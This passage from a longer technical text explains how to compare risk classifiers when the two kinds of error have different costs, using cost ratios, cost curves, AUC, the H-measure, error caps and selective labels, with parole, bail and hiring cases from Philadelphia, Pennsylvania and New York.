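If a rubber band were stretched around all the points, including the corners for releasing everyone and denying everyone, the sliding line would always touch the band before any point inside it. Provost and Fawcett call the upper left part of this band the ROC convex hull. A classifier below this hull never has the lowest expected cost, whatever the error costs and the base rate, so a developer can discard it before anyone has agreed on a cost ratio.

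Here are three invented classifiers for 1,000 prisoners, of whom 200 would fail on parole:

| | Would-be successes denied (of 800) | Would-be failures denied (of 200) | Total cost if both errors cost 1 | Total cost if a missed offence costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 (5%) | 100 (50%) | 140 | 1,040 |
| Y | 160 (20%) | 120 (60%) | 240 | 960 |
| Z | 320 (40%) | 180 (90%) | 340 | 520 |
| Release everyone | 0 | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
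| Deny everyone | 800 (100%) | 200 (100%) | 800 | 800 |

If the two errors have equal costs, the slope is 4 and the line touches X. If a missed offence is ten times as bad as an unwarranted denial, the slope falls to 0.4 and the line touches Z. Y is inside the hull, so it never has the lowest total cost. It comes closest at a ratio of 3.5, where its total is 440 and X and Z are both at 390.

X is best if a missed offence is between 0.4 and 3.5 times as bad as an unwarranted denial, and Z is best if it is between 3.5 and 24 times as bad. Below 0.4 the board should release everyone, and above 24 it should deny everyone. Members who put the ratio anywhere from 4 to 20 can therefore agree on Z without agreeing on the ratio.

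The base rate also affects the slope. If 40% of prisoners would fail, the switch from X to Z comes at a ratio of 1.3 instead of 3.5. Two boards that both consider a missed offence twice as bad as a needless detention could therefore reasonably choose different classifiers if their base rates differ. This assumes that each classifier's error rates stay the same when the base rate changes, which may not be true if the mix of prisoners changes too.

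A board can do better than Y without building a new classifier. If it applies X to a random four-sevenths of the prisoners and Z to the rest, it makes the same 160 unwarranted denials as Y but stops about 134 would-be failures instead of 120. Provost and Fawcett recommend such hybrids when an error rate must stay within a limit. As with Agarwal and colleagues' random mix of classifiers, prisoners might object that a lottery decides which rule applies to them.

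Real tools also have points inside the hull. On Greenwood's burglary scale, lowering the cut-off for a long sentence from 7 to 6 adds 18 needless long sentences and catches 11 more high-rate offenders. Lowering it again to 5 adds another 36 and catches another 41. The second step catches more high-rate offenders per needless long sentence than the first, so a court willing to take the first step should take both, and no cost ratio makes 6 the best cut-off.

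The cost ratio also drops out of the comparison when the number of people selected is fixed. If an employer will interview exactly 20 of 100 applicants, each additional good applicant a classifier overlooks means one more bad applicant gets an interview, so the classifier that makes the fewest errors of one kind also makes the fewest of the other. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates decisions with a fixed quota from decisions that a user can make one at a time. The employer can choose between classifiers without settling the ratio, provided that each kind of error costs the same for every applicant, but it needs the ratio to decide how many people to interview.

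### Cost curves and weighted accuracy

Few people can judge slopes by eye. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, redraw the graph so that nobody has to. They put the costs and the base rate on the horizontal axis as a single number, which they call the probability cost:

(G × share who would fail) / (G × share who would fail + D × share who would succeed)

The vertical axis shows expected cost as a fraction of the cost of getting every case wrong. Each classifier is a straight line. Its height at the left edge is the share of would-be successes denied, and its height at the right edge is the share of would-be failures released. X's line therefore rises from 5% to 50%, and Z's line falls from 40% to 10%.

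In the example, equal costs correspond to a probability cost of 0.2, where the lines for X, Y and Z have heights of 14%, 24% and 34%. A cost ratio of ten to one corresponds to 0.71, where the heights are 37%, 34% and 19%. The board finds its probability cost on the horizontal axis and picks the classifier with the lowest line at that point. The vertical distance between two lines shows how much the choice between them matters.

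Drummond and Holte give an example from Japanese credit records that compares a decision tree with a rule that tests a single attribute. Their lines cross at 0.445, which is also the share of positive cases in the dataset. A researcher who compared the two by accuracy on those records would find them equally good, although at almost every other combination of costs and base rate, one is better than the other.

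On the same graph, releasing everyone is a diagonal line rising from 0 to 100%, and denying everyone is a diagonal falling from 100% to 0. A classifier is worth using only where its line is below both. Domingos tested MetaCost against two ways of rebalancing the data at cost ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10 to 1. Drummond and Holte approximately repeated his rebalancing experiments on one dataset. At 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, none of the resulting decision trees did better than putting every case in the same class. A table of average costs can easily hide this, because one method will still have the lowest figure.

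For a user who does know the ratio, Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, propose a single figure called weighted accuracy. It is ordinary accuracy, except that each case counts in proportion to the cost of getting it wrong. In their example, 20 of 100 cases are positive and missing one is nine times as bad as a false alarm. In parole terms, 20 of 100 prisoners would fail, and a missed offence is nine times as bad as an unwarranted denial. One classifier releases everyone. The other denies 15 of the 20 would-be failures and 30 of the 80 would-be successes, so its weighted accuracy is

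(9 × 15 + 50) / (9 × 20 + 80) = 71%

The last column of this table reverses their ratio:

| | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy if a missed offence is 9 times as bad | Weighted accuracy if an unwarranted denial is 9 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everyone | 80% | 31% | 97% |
| Deny 45 prisoners | 65% | 71% | 63% |

If correct decisions have no cost, weighted accuracy equals 1 minus the normalized cost on Drummond and Holte's vertical axis. It ranks classifiers the same way total cost does, so its main advantage is that it looks like a familiar percentage. But a parole board can learn very little from a vendor's weighted accuracy of 97% unless the vendor also gives the ratio of error costs. Lombardo and colleagues also show how to reweight the cases when the base rate in the test data differs from the base rate where the classifier will be used.

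### Averaging over many ratios

Researchers often want to compare classifiers using one number that does not depend on a ratio of error costs. The most popular is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. For parole, this is the chance that a randomly chosen person who would fail on parole has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who would succeed.

Hand argues that comparing classifiers by AUC involves hidden assumptions about the relative costs of the two errors. Suppose a board uses the lowest-cost threshold for each possible cost ratio, then takes a weighted average of the resulting costs. The AUC amounts to such an average, but its weights come from the classifier's own scores. In one of Hand's illustrations, a researcher who uses the AUC to compare a logistic regression with a decision tree in effect assumes an 80% chance that one error is nine times as serious as the other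 when testing the regression, but only a 20% chance when testing the tree. This makes no sense, because the harm of a missed offence does not depend on which classifier is used.

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every classifier:

H = 1 − (classifier's average cost) / (average cost of a score that carries no information)

A useless score gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. By default, the weight on each ratio is proportional to c(1 − c), where c is D / (D + G), the threshold for denial. About half of the weight then goes to ratios below two to one in either direction, and 95% to ratios below ten to one. A parole board whose members all consider a missed offence ten times as bad as a wrongful denial would get a result based mostly on ratios they reject. Hand advises anyone who knows more about the costs to use their own weights and also report the default result.

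AUC and H can rank models differently. On a small set of bank customers, Hand found that one model had an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038, while a second had a higher AUC, 0.591, but a lower H, 0.035. Both models were barely better than guessing, so the example does not show how often the choice of measure would change a serious decision.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, describe a later default that centers the weights on a ratio set by the base rate. If 20% of parolees fail, the weights center on a missed offence being four times as bad as an unwarranted denial. If 40% fail, they center on 1.5 times as bad. They reason that a rare class would hardly be worth detecting if missing its members also did little harm. This is plausible for bank fraud, but a crime does not become less harmful when more parolees commit one. Developers adopt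 the same ratios without noticing when they balance their training data.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) defend the AUC in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They consider Hand's assumption that users always choose the threshold with the lowest cost too optimistic, because many users know nothing about ROC curves and the best threshold on test data may not be the best one later. If a user instead takes a random person's score as the threshold, and every probability cost is equally likely, expected cost falls steadily as the AUC rises, with the same weights for every classifier. This makes the AUC coherent, but only for a user who ignores costs when setting the threshold. Even with a perfect ranking, that user's expected cost would be a quarter of the maximum. A parole board that derives its threshold from a ratio of error costs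 has little reason to care about that average.

Averaging only over the cost ratios that people actually hold is more useful. If board members think a missed offence is between 4 and 10 times as bad as an unwarranted denial, their thresholds for denial run from 20% down to 9.1%. Flores and colleagues would raise any score below 9.1% to 9.1% and lower any score above 20% to 20%. They then calculate the average squared error and subtract the part that this clipping makes unavoidable. The result is proportional to the average cost over the disputed thresholds. Whether a prisoner scores 60% or 90% does not affect the result, because every member would deny parole either way.

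Flores and colleagues tested this on tamoxifen, which doctors give some women to prevent breast cancer. Guidelines variously recommend it above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. They compared four models, one of them trained with the 2% threshold in mind. That model came last on ordinary squared error, with 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. When only thresholds from 1.66% to 3% counted, it came first, with 0.000545 against 0.000662. This is only one dataset, but it shows that averaging over irrelevant thresholds can lead doctors to reject the most useful model.

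Few researchers evaluate classifiers this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At both ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, which gives both kinds of error equal weight.

### Capping one error instead of pricing it

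People who disagree about what an error costs may still agree on a maximum rate for it. Neyman-Pearson classification caps one error rate and minimizes the other. If a parole board decides to release no more than 20% of would-be failures, it must choose Z from the three classifiers above. If it decides to deny no more than 10% of would-be successes, it must choose X. The board still has to decide which error to limit, and that decision largely determines how it trades one error against the other, as a cost ratio would.

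A classifier that keeps its error rate under a cap on past records may exceed the cap in use. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, use a method that allows for this. If a bank wants to be 90% sure of approving no more than 10% of future defaulters, it needs the records of at least 22 past defaulters, kept separate from the training data. If the true approval rate for defaulters were 10%, the chance of refusing all 22 would be 0.9²², or just under 10%. A bank with only 22 such records must therefore set its cut-off strictly enough to refuse all of them, while a bank with many more can approve a few.

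This guarantee is the main advantage over cost ratios. In simulations, Fan and colleagues searched for costs that would keep a cost-sensitive classifier within the same limits. When they retrained it on new samples, it exceeded the cap in 63 to 88% of runs, compared with less than 5% for their own methods.

They also added a fairness constraint, which limits the difference between two groups' rates of unwarranted denial. They tested it on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, 22% of whom defaulted, and treated the model's predictions as lending decisions. The cap allowed the bank to approve up to 10% of defaulters, and the fairness constraint allowed a gap of up to five percentage points between men and women.

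| Method | Defaulters approved | Good payers refused | Average gap between men and women in good payers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 63.3% | 5.8% | 1.6 points |
| Cap only | 8.8% | 70.1% | 5.0 points |
| Cap and fairness constraint, simpler version | 8.1% | 72.1% | 2.1 points |
| Cap and fairness constraint, more flexible version | 8.9% | 70.1% | 2.6 points |

Using the cap alone broke the five-point limit in 46% of 1,000 runs. Adding the fairness constraint reduced this to between 3 and 6%. The cap led the bank to refuse many good payers, and the constraint added few or none to that number.

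With the cap, the bank makes about 120 fewer bad loans per 1,000 customers but refuses about 500 more good payers, roughly four for each bad loan prevented. A bank that considered a default only three times as bad as a lost customer would have done better with the ordinary random forest. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits established lenders that can afford to turn away business. But refusal also harms good payers, and the constraint is satisfied even though the bank refuses about seven in ten of them, men and women alike. The method also uses a separate cut-off for each sex, which US law forbids for employment tests.

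A parole board that wanted to protect prisoners would cap unwarranted denials instead of unwarranted grants. To check whether it stayed under the cap, it would have to know how the prisoners it denied would have behaved if released.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose a parole board considers 1,000 prisoners and releases 600, of whom 90 reoffend. The board can count those 90 errors, but it can't observe how many of the 400 prisoners it denied would have reoffended. It may therefore have denied parole to anywhere from 0% to 44% (400 of 910) of the prisoners who would not have reoffended.

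The effect on total cost depends on the ratio between the costs of the two errors. If a missed offence costs 10 and an unwarranted denial costs 1, the board's errors cost between 900 and 1,300 in total. If those costs are reversed, the total is between 90 and 4,090. The more weight a person gives to unwarranted denials, the less they can learn from the records about how well the board is doing.

Past decisions determine whose outcomes anyone sees, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that bail decisions censor the outcomes that risk tools are meant to predict. The same happens in hiring, where no database records whether Kyle Behm would have been good at the supermarket job he applied for.

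Like the firm in Liao and Naghizadeh's model, a parole board cannot learn from the people it wrongly rejects. When it wrongly grants parole, the failure appears in the next set of training data, so retraining can correct the error, but a wrongful denial produces no new evidence.

A developer might fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that denied prisoners would have behaved like released prisoners with the same records. This assumption fails if the board knew something relevant that the records leave out. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files. At their hearings, the board learns that 50 have somewhere to live and releases only them. Five of those released reoffend, so the model gives everyone with this file a risk of 10%. If the true risk of the other 50 is 40%, an auditor using the model would conclude that 45 of the denials were unwarranted, but the real number would be 30. *Robust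 Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring unrecorded information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

Researchers have tried several ways to address this problem. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) models bail decisions with a hypothetical unrecorded factor that affects both the judge's decision and the defendant's behavior. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a range of possible results when judges may have had information missing from the records. The range narrows to a single result only under the same two conditions as the results on counterfactual losses.

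One of those conditions is that everyone had some chance of either decision. It often fails, since some defendants are not eligible for bail at all. For such cases, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes a different assumption, that the developer can treat a certain kind of person as a failure if many experts consistently reject such people. This may be reasonable when the experts are good at predicting, but it is a poor way to find unwarranted denials. If every member of a parole board shared a prejudice against some group, the method would record the board's denials as correct.

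*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method for filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. The alternative is to find or create cases in which similar people received different decisions.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some judges release more defendants than others. If a court assigns cases roughly at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, and the lenient judges' records show what happened to people whom strict judges would have jailed. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used this variation in leniency to compare New York City's judges with an algorithm.

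Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, and 180 of them fail to appear in court. The strict judge releases 700, and 105 fail to appear. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, then the 200 additional releases account for the 75 additional failures, and the other 125 defendants came to court. We can therefore estimate that the strict judge would make 125 unwarranted detentions among these 200 defendants, which we could not estimate from his own records alone.

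To test an algorithm by a procedure called contraction, researchers start with the lenient judge's 900 released defendants, whose behavior they know, and use the algorithm to choose 200 of them to detain. If 110 of those 200 had failed to appear, 70 failures would remain among the other 700. The strict judge also released 700 defendants but had 105 failures, so the algorithm would have made better choices.

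In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, following the algorithm's ranking would have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the jailing rate by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. They found such gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear, because New York law did not let judges consider the risk of new offences when setting bail. Both figures depend on estimates of how some jailed defendants would have behaved, so they require stronger assumptions than contraction does.

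Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results in national data. They also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions and concluded that judges were treating "noise" as useful information. This suggests that some unwarranted detentions come from inconsistency rather than deliberate caution. If so, a court could prevent them without accepting more missed appearances.

The comparison assumes that the court doesn't send harder cases to particular judges, and that a judge affects the outcome only by releasing or detaining the defendant. If lenient judges also ordered closer supervision, for example, their defendants might do better for that reason. The estimate of 125 unwarranted detentions also assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. Contraction doesn't need this assumption, because it compares total failures. But it tests an algorithm only on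 defendants whom a lenient judge has already approved for release, not when it decides alone.

Neither calculation reveals anything about the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and studies more formally what researchers can learn from differences between decision-makers.

For parole, the method needs boards or panels that differ in leniency and hear similar cases. Louisiana's 2024 law leaves no such variation for prisoners with a moderate or high TIGER rating. The state can still learn from people it paroled before the law, such as Alonzo Allen, but that evidence will become less relevant as policing and the prison population change.

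### Choosing some uncertain applicants on purpose

An employer can also gather the missing evidence by interviewing some applicants whose prospects are uncertain. Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman developed this idea in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020). An ordinary screening algorithm selects the applicants with the highest predicted chance of success. Theirs adds a bonus to an applicant's score when the prediction is uncertain, so it ranks people by how good they might plausibly turn out to be.

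For example, one applicant might resemble thousands of past applicants and have a predicted chance of 30%, give or take two percentage points. Another might have an unusual background and a predicted chance of 25%, give or take ten. The ordinary algorithm would choose the first, but the exploring algorithm adds the margin of uncertainty to each prediction and chooses the second, at 35% against 32%. The employer then adds the interview result to its data. If people with that background do badly, the uncertainty shrinks and the bonus disappears. If they do well, the employer has found good applicants it would otherwise have kept rejecting.

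Li, Raymond and Bergman tested this on past applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. Their algorithm selected a more diverse group than the company's recruiters did, and the people it selected were more likely to be hired after an interview. An ordinary algorithm also improved the hiring rate, but chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. To estimate how applicants who weren't interviewed would have fared, the researchers relied partly on differences between lenient and strict screeners, so the evidence for this remedy depends in part on the assumptions behind the previous one.

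The company did not use the algorithm to make real decisions, and "success" meant getting the job, not doing it well. If interviewers are biased against a group, the data from exploration will lead the algorithm to reject that group with more certainty. The method also assumes that results arrive quickly and that what the employer learns about one applicant applies to later ones with similar records. An American employer would need legal advice if its model used race or sex to estimate how uncertain an applicant's prospects were, because the exploration bonus could then amount to adjusting scores by group.

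Exploration is harder to justify in parole. The board that denies parole at a risk of 9.1% or more could release 100 prisoners whom its model scores at 12%, to test that score. If the score is right, about 12 will reoffend, and the total error cost, by the board's own weights, will be 32 higher than if it had denied them all. If their true risk is 6%, the total will be 34 lower, and the board can release similar prisoners in future. A hundred releases would only just be enough to tell the two cases apart.

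The experiment looks like a reasonable risk by these figures, but the victims of those 12 offences would be people who never agreed to take part. An employer that interviews a weak applicant, by contrast, mostly wastes its own time. A parole board could reduce the harm by limiting the experiment to prisoners just above the threshold whose likely offences are minor, but the results would then apply only to similar prisoners.

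## Cost ratios in parole forecasting

American parole boards have used risk forecasts since the 1920s. Berk (2011), in *Balancing the costs of forecasting errors in parole decisions*, writes that forecasters have almost universally treated false positives and false negatives as equally costly, usually without saying so. In his Star Wars example, a board that treats every prisoner as Darth Vader keeps every Luke Skywalker in prison, while a board that treats every prisoner as Luke releases every Vader. He argues that the relative costs of the two errors should determine the balance between them. He and his colleagues had already tried this approach in Philadelphia.

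### Ten to one in Philadelphia

In 2005, Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department asked the University of Pennsylvania to forecast which of its clients would commit murder. The department supervised about 50,000 people, and a typical officer had 150 to 200 cases, so most clients reported only once a month. In 2006, its clients made up 22% of the people arrested for murder in the city and 16% of the murder victims. The department wanted to use the forecasts to give more staff time to the most dangerous clients, not to decide who should go free.

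Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, used the records of more than 60,000 people who began supervision between January 2002 and June 2004. They counted anyone charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years as a failure. About 1% of the people were charged.

The researchers asked department officials how bad each error would be. The officials thought that missing a future murderer would be very serious, but they were not much concerned about false alarms. A false alarm meant closer supervision and more services, not detention, for someone who might well commit some other serious crime. When the researchers pressed for a number, the officials agreed that missing a murderer was about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

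Berk and colleagues built this ratio into a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees:

1. Draw a random sample of people who faced a homicide charge and a separate random sample of people who did not.
2. Grow a decision tree on the combined sample. At each branch, consider only a few randomly chosen facts, such as age or past gun convictions, and split on the one that best separates the two groups.
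3. Repeat this hundreds of times with new samples.
4. Let each tree vote on the people who were not in its sample, and flag anyone whom most of these trees predict will face a homicide charge.

The sizes of the two samples control how many people the forest flags. If the homicide cases make up a larger share, more trees vote "homicide". Berk and colleagues adjusted the sizes by trial and error until the forest produced about ten false alarms for each homicide it missed. They then checked it on records that they had set aside:

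| | Future homicide charges caught | Future homicide charges missed | False alarms | False alarms per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, training records | 1 | 321 | 1 | 0.003 |
| Random forest, training records | 137 | 185 | 1,764 | 9.5 |
| Random forest, new records | 147 | 198 | 2,193 | 11.1 |

The logistic regression, which used the usual 50% threshold, classified 99% of people correctly but was almost useless. The random forest correctly predicted 43% of the future homicide charges in both sets of records. Among the people it flagged in the new records, 6.3% later faced a homicide charge, about six times the rate for all clients. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, because police seem to make an arrest in fewer than half of the city's murders.

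Berk and colleagues included race among the predictors. Leaving it out raised the forecasting error by 2%, and they suggested that the city might accept the larger error to make the forecasts more legitimate. They did not report error rates by race, so the article does not show whether Black clients received more than their share of false alarms.

The department set up a special unit for flagged clients, where officers had fewer than 20 cases each and could offer therapy and job training. Some clients committed new crimes before the unit could help them. Philadelphia's judges then asked for the same forecasts to help set bail. A false alarm would then mean time in jail instead of extra meetings with an officer, and nobody had chosen the 10:1 ratio with jail in mind.

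In *The Role of Race in Forecasts of Violent Crime*, Berk (2009) used a cost ratio of 20:1, which corresponds to a threshold of 4.8%. He counted people on probation or parole as failures if they committed a homicide or attempted homicide, or if they were the victim of one. A high risk of becoming a victim is a good reason to offer someone help, but it does not justify detaining them. Berk also warns that forecasts built from data on people already under supervision may not suit release decisions, because prisoners seeking parole are a different population.

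### Error counts in place of costs

In a letter to the journal that published the Philadelphia forecasts, Seed (2009) objected to how Berk and colleagues had used the cost ratio. Seed points out in the letter, *The use of cost information when defining critical values for prediction*, that a 10:1 cost ratio means flagging everyone with a risk of at least 1/11, or 9.1%, however many errors of each kind result, rather than aiming for ten false alarms per missed homicide. DeKay found the same confusion between cost ratios and error counts in readings of Blackstone's ratio.

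Seed then added up the error costs, counting a false alarm as 1 and a missed homicide as 10. On the new records, the forest's total was 2,193 + 10 × 198 = 4,173. If the department had flagged nobody, it would have missed all 345 homicide charges, for a total of 3,450. (Seed gives 3,480 because he counts 348 charges.) By the officials' own ratio, the department would have done better to ignore the forecasts. On the training records, even the logistic regression had a lower total than the forest (3,211 against 3,614).

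The forest did badly by this measure because it flagged too many people. Those it flagged had an average risk of 6.3%, well below the 9.1% threshold, and the people who only just qualified presumably had a lower risk than that. The forest raised about 15 false alarms for each future homicide charge it caught, so using it was better than flagging nobody only if a missed homicide was at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

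Elkan's formula for rebalancing data would have come closer to the officials' stated ratio. Applied to the training records, it gives a sampling ratio of 322 homicide cases to about 2,968 others. A random forest's votes only roughly approximate probabilities, so the developer would still need to check the result against actual outcomes.

Seed's calculations are correct, but they don't establish whether the forest or the ratio was at fault. He suspects that 10:1 was too low, and at 100:1 the forest would have cut the total cost by more than a third. The officials were happy with the error tables and said that extra supervision might be a good idea for a flagged client anyway, which suggests that they considered a false alarm less than a tenth as bad as a murder. If so, the forecasts may have matched their values better than the 10:1 ratio they gave. But Seed describes a false alarm as keeping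 someone in prison unnecessarily, and if judges used the forecasts to decide who stays in prison, a ratio above 15:1 would be much harder to defend.

Seed would have liked the article to compare the forest with a carefully built logistic regression that used a 9.1% threshold. The article's regression used a threshold suited to equal costs, so its failure is weak evidence against logistic regression.

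### Who should choose the ratio

In Philadelphia, a few administrators who knew the work chose the cost ratio in private conversations, but they were not neutral. Berk and colleagues note that murders largely determine how the press and public judge the department. Making a client attend needless appointments does not damage the department's reputation in the same way. Officials in that position have a reason to set a higher ratio than the people they supervise would.

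In a survey experiment, 575 Americans read about a risk assessment and chose a cost ratio for it. The researchers randomly varied the seriousness of the offence and the stage of the criminal process. Respondents preferred ratios that allowed more false positives than false negatives, but they accepted fewer false positives than existing risk tools allow. Their choices also depended on how serious the offence was. The researchers suggest using public opinion as another way to find the right ratio.

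The result is a good reason to question ratios that agencies set alone. It also counts against using one ratio for every offence, as a tool that predicts "any new arrest" does. But the survey evidence is not conclusive. Respondents' choices depended partly on how comfortable they were with numbers, so some may not have chosen what they meant to. If respondents were thinking about how many false positives they would tolerate for each false negative, they gave a ratio of errors. A developer who treated it as a ratio of costs would repeat the mistake that Seed found.

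A legislature or parole board could use such surveys to check its own choice of ratio. It would help to show people the errors each ratio produces, as the researchers did with officials in Philadelphia, and to ask again whenever the forecasts are used for a new purpose. The ratio should also be public, so that prisoners and victims can dispute it.

### Forecasts for Pennsylvania's parole board

Pennsylvania went further than Philadelphia by giving forecasts to the officials who decide on parole. In September 2008, after parolees had shot and killed two police officers, Governor Edward Rendell ordered a review of the parole system. The National Institute of Justice later paid for a new forecasting tool, also a random forest. It predicted one of three outcomes for each prisoner: an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for another crime, or no arrest. It also rated the reliability of each prediction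 as low, medium or high, based on how strongly the trees agreed.

The board did not have to follow the forecasts. Berk (2016), in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*, studied how they affected its decisions. Because the state introduced the system gradually, some prisoners' forecasts were ready before their hearings and others' were not. Berk compared these two groups as if prisoners had been assigned to them at random. The groups were alike in race, age, test scores and prison misconduct, but 54% of prisoners with a forecast were serving time for a violent crime, compared with 34% of those without.

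Berk and Fink (2016) explain this difference in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Machine Learning Forecasts on Board Decisions*, a longer report on the same project. For the first five months, only board members received forecasts, and they interviewed only prisoners with violent convictions. Hearing examiners, who interviewed the others, received forecasts later. The groups therefore differed in who made the decision as well as in the prisoners' crimes.

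Among 14,283 prisoners seeking parole for the first time, the board released 62% when it had no forecast and 58% when it had one. Berk thinks the difference is probably too small to matter. Part of it may come from the groups' different shares of prisoners with violent convictions. The board paroled 52% of these prisoners and 62% of the others, so a share 20 points higher would by itself lower the release rate by about two points.

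This table shows the share of first-time applicants whom the board paroled when the forecast had high reliability. The tool produced forecasts for everyone, but in the "without" columns they came too late for the hearing:

| Forecast | Nonviolent conviction, without | Nonviolent conviction, with | Violent conviction, without | Violent conviction, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 70% | 73% | 58% | 60% |
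| Arrest for a nonviolent crime | 51% | 52% | 47% | 45% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 54% | 39% | 40% | 41% |

Most of the figures barely change, which Berk attributes to the board already using much of the same information. The exception is prisoners convicted of nonviolent crimes who were forecast to commit violent ones. The board paroled 54% of them without the forecast and 39% with it. A forecast could add the most information for this group, since their convictions did not indicate a risk of violence, but Berk does not say how many prisoners the group contained.

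Berk also concludes that the forecasts changed the mix of people released. To test this, he trained a model on decisions the board made with forecasts, then applied it to 5,153 prisoners whose forecasts had arrived too late. The model predicted the opposite outcome for 17% of the prisoners the board had paroled and 48% of those it had denied. Berk warns against taking these figures literally. If the board had released 62% of these prisoners, the predictions would have differed from its decisions in about 29% of cases. Such models misclassified about 30% of the board's decisions anyway, so ordinary prediction errors could account for all of the differences.

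The evidence on re-arrests is stronger. Berk compared first-time applicants whom the board released in 2011 and 2012, before the forecasts were in regular use, with those released in 2013, a total of 10,381 people. He allowed for a steady trend and looked for a sudden change when regular use began. The odds of an arrest for a violent crime, relative to no arrest, fell by 34%, and the odds of an arrest for another crime fell by 19%. Given the starting odds he reports, arrests for violent crime fell from about 3.3% of parolees to 2.3%, and other arrests from about 31% to 27%. Moving the changeover date by up to three months made little difference.

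Berk admits that the effect may seem implausibly large given how little the board's decisions changed. If the board used to release 62 of every 100 applicants and now releases 58, it refuses four more. Even if police would have arrested all four, refusing them would not quite explain the fall in arrests alone, and no forecast is that accurate. Either the mix of parolees changed more than the early data show, or something else, such as a change in supervision, reduced arrests at about the same time. Berk knew of no such change but could not rule one out.

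The evaluation also measured only unwarranted grants, and a board could lower its re-arrest rate simply by refusing more people.

### Refusals in New York

New York provides better evidence of unwarranted denials. In 2011, the state's legislature told the parole board to focus on rehabilitation and risk instead of the original crime, and the board adopted COMPAS. In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) examined the board's decisions from 2012 to 2015, when it released about 20% of the men it considered. They trained a model to predict arrests within three years, using 91 facts about each of 4,168 men the board had released. They then used the model to score the men the board had refused.

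The two groups had very similar predicted risks. Among men released in a given year, on average 31% were arrested again within three years and 6.9% were arrested for a violent felony. Laqueur and Copus predict that if the board had released everyone, the figures would have been 35% and 8%. Choosing whom to release by lottery would give the same averages as releasing everyone, so the board's choices were only slightly better than chance at avoiding arrests.

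These predictions could be wrong because the model was trained only on men whom the board had chosen to release, a problem known as selective labels. Laqueur and Copus therefore checked the model on 6,784 men whom the board refused and the prison later released when their sentences expired. Its predictions were about right for arrests in general but underestimated arrests for violent felonies, at 9% when the actual rate was 11.7%. They also checked it on men released in 2017, when the board became more lenient. The model predicted that 15% would be arrested within a year, and 17.6% were. If the additional men released because of this leniency accounted for the whole difference, their risk was about 50% higher than predicted.

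To be cautious, Laqueur and Copus also calculated what the board could have achieved in 2015 if the men it refused were twice as risky as the model predicted:

| | Actual | If the predictions are right | If refused men are twice as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share released, with the same arrest rates among those released | 20% | 80% | 49% |
| Share of those released who have any new arrest, with the same number released | 33% | 10% | 17% |
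| Share of those released who have a violent felony arrest, with the same number released | 6% | 2% | 3% |

The last two rows show that the board could have halved arrests by releasing different men, without keeping more men in prison. If the aim is to avoid crime, no cost ratio can justify the board's choices, because releasing those other men would have reduced both unwarranted grants and unwarranted denials.

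In the first row, releasing more men at the same arrest rate means more arrests in total. On the cautious assumption, the board could have released another 29 of every 100 applicants. About ten of them would have had a new arrest, including about two for a violent felony. If only violent felonies count, refusing these 29 men makes sense only if a violent felony is at least about 16 times as bad as an unwarranted denial. If every arrest counts equally, an arrest need only be twice as bad as an unwarranted denial.

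The men whose sentences expired also allow a direct count of unwarranted denials, which is rare. Nearly 6,000 of the 6,784 had no arrest for a violent felony in the three years after they left prison, or about 7.5 for each man who did. Half of them had left prison within about nine months of their last hearing, so that denial could prevent only the crimes they would have committed in those months. Waiting did not seem to make them safer either, since an extra year in prison was associated with a 5% higher rate of new arrests and no change in arrests for violent felonies. The count leaves out men serving life sentences, whose terms never expire.

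Laqueur and Copus express these losses as arrests and releases and do not put a price on them. They cannot tell whether the board misjudged risk or cared more about something else. Only about 1% of men convicted of second-degree murder were arrested for a violent felony after release, compared with almost 12% of men convicted of third-degree burglary. A board that worries about retribution, or about headlines if a murderer kills again, may refuse to release the man convicted of murder even though he is the safer of the two. State law allows the board to consider whether release would make the crime seem less serious, so some refusals that were mistakes about risk may still have been lawful.

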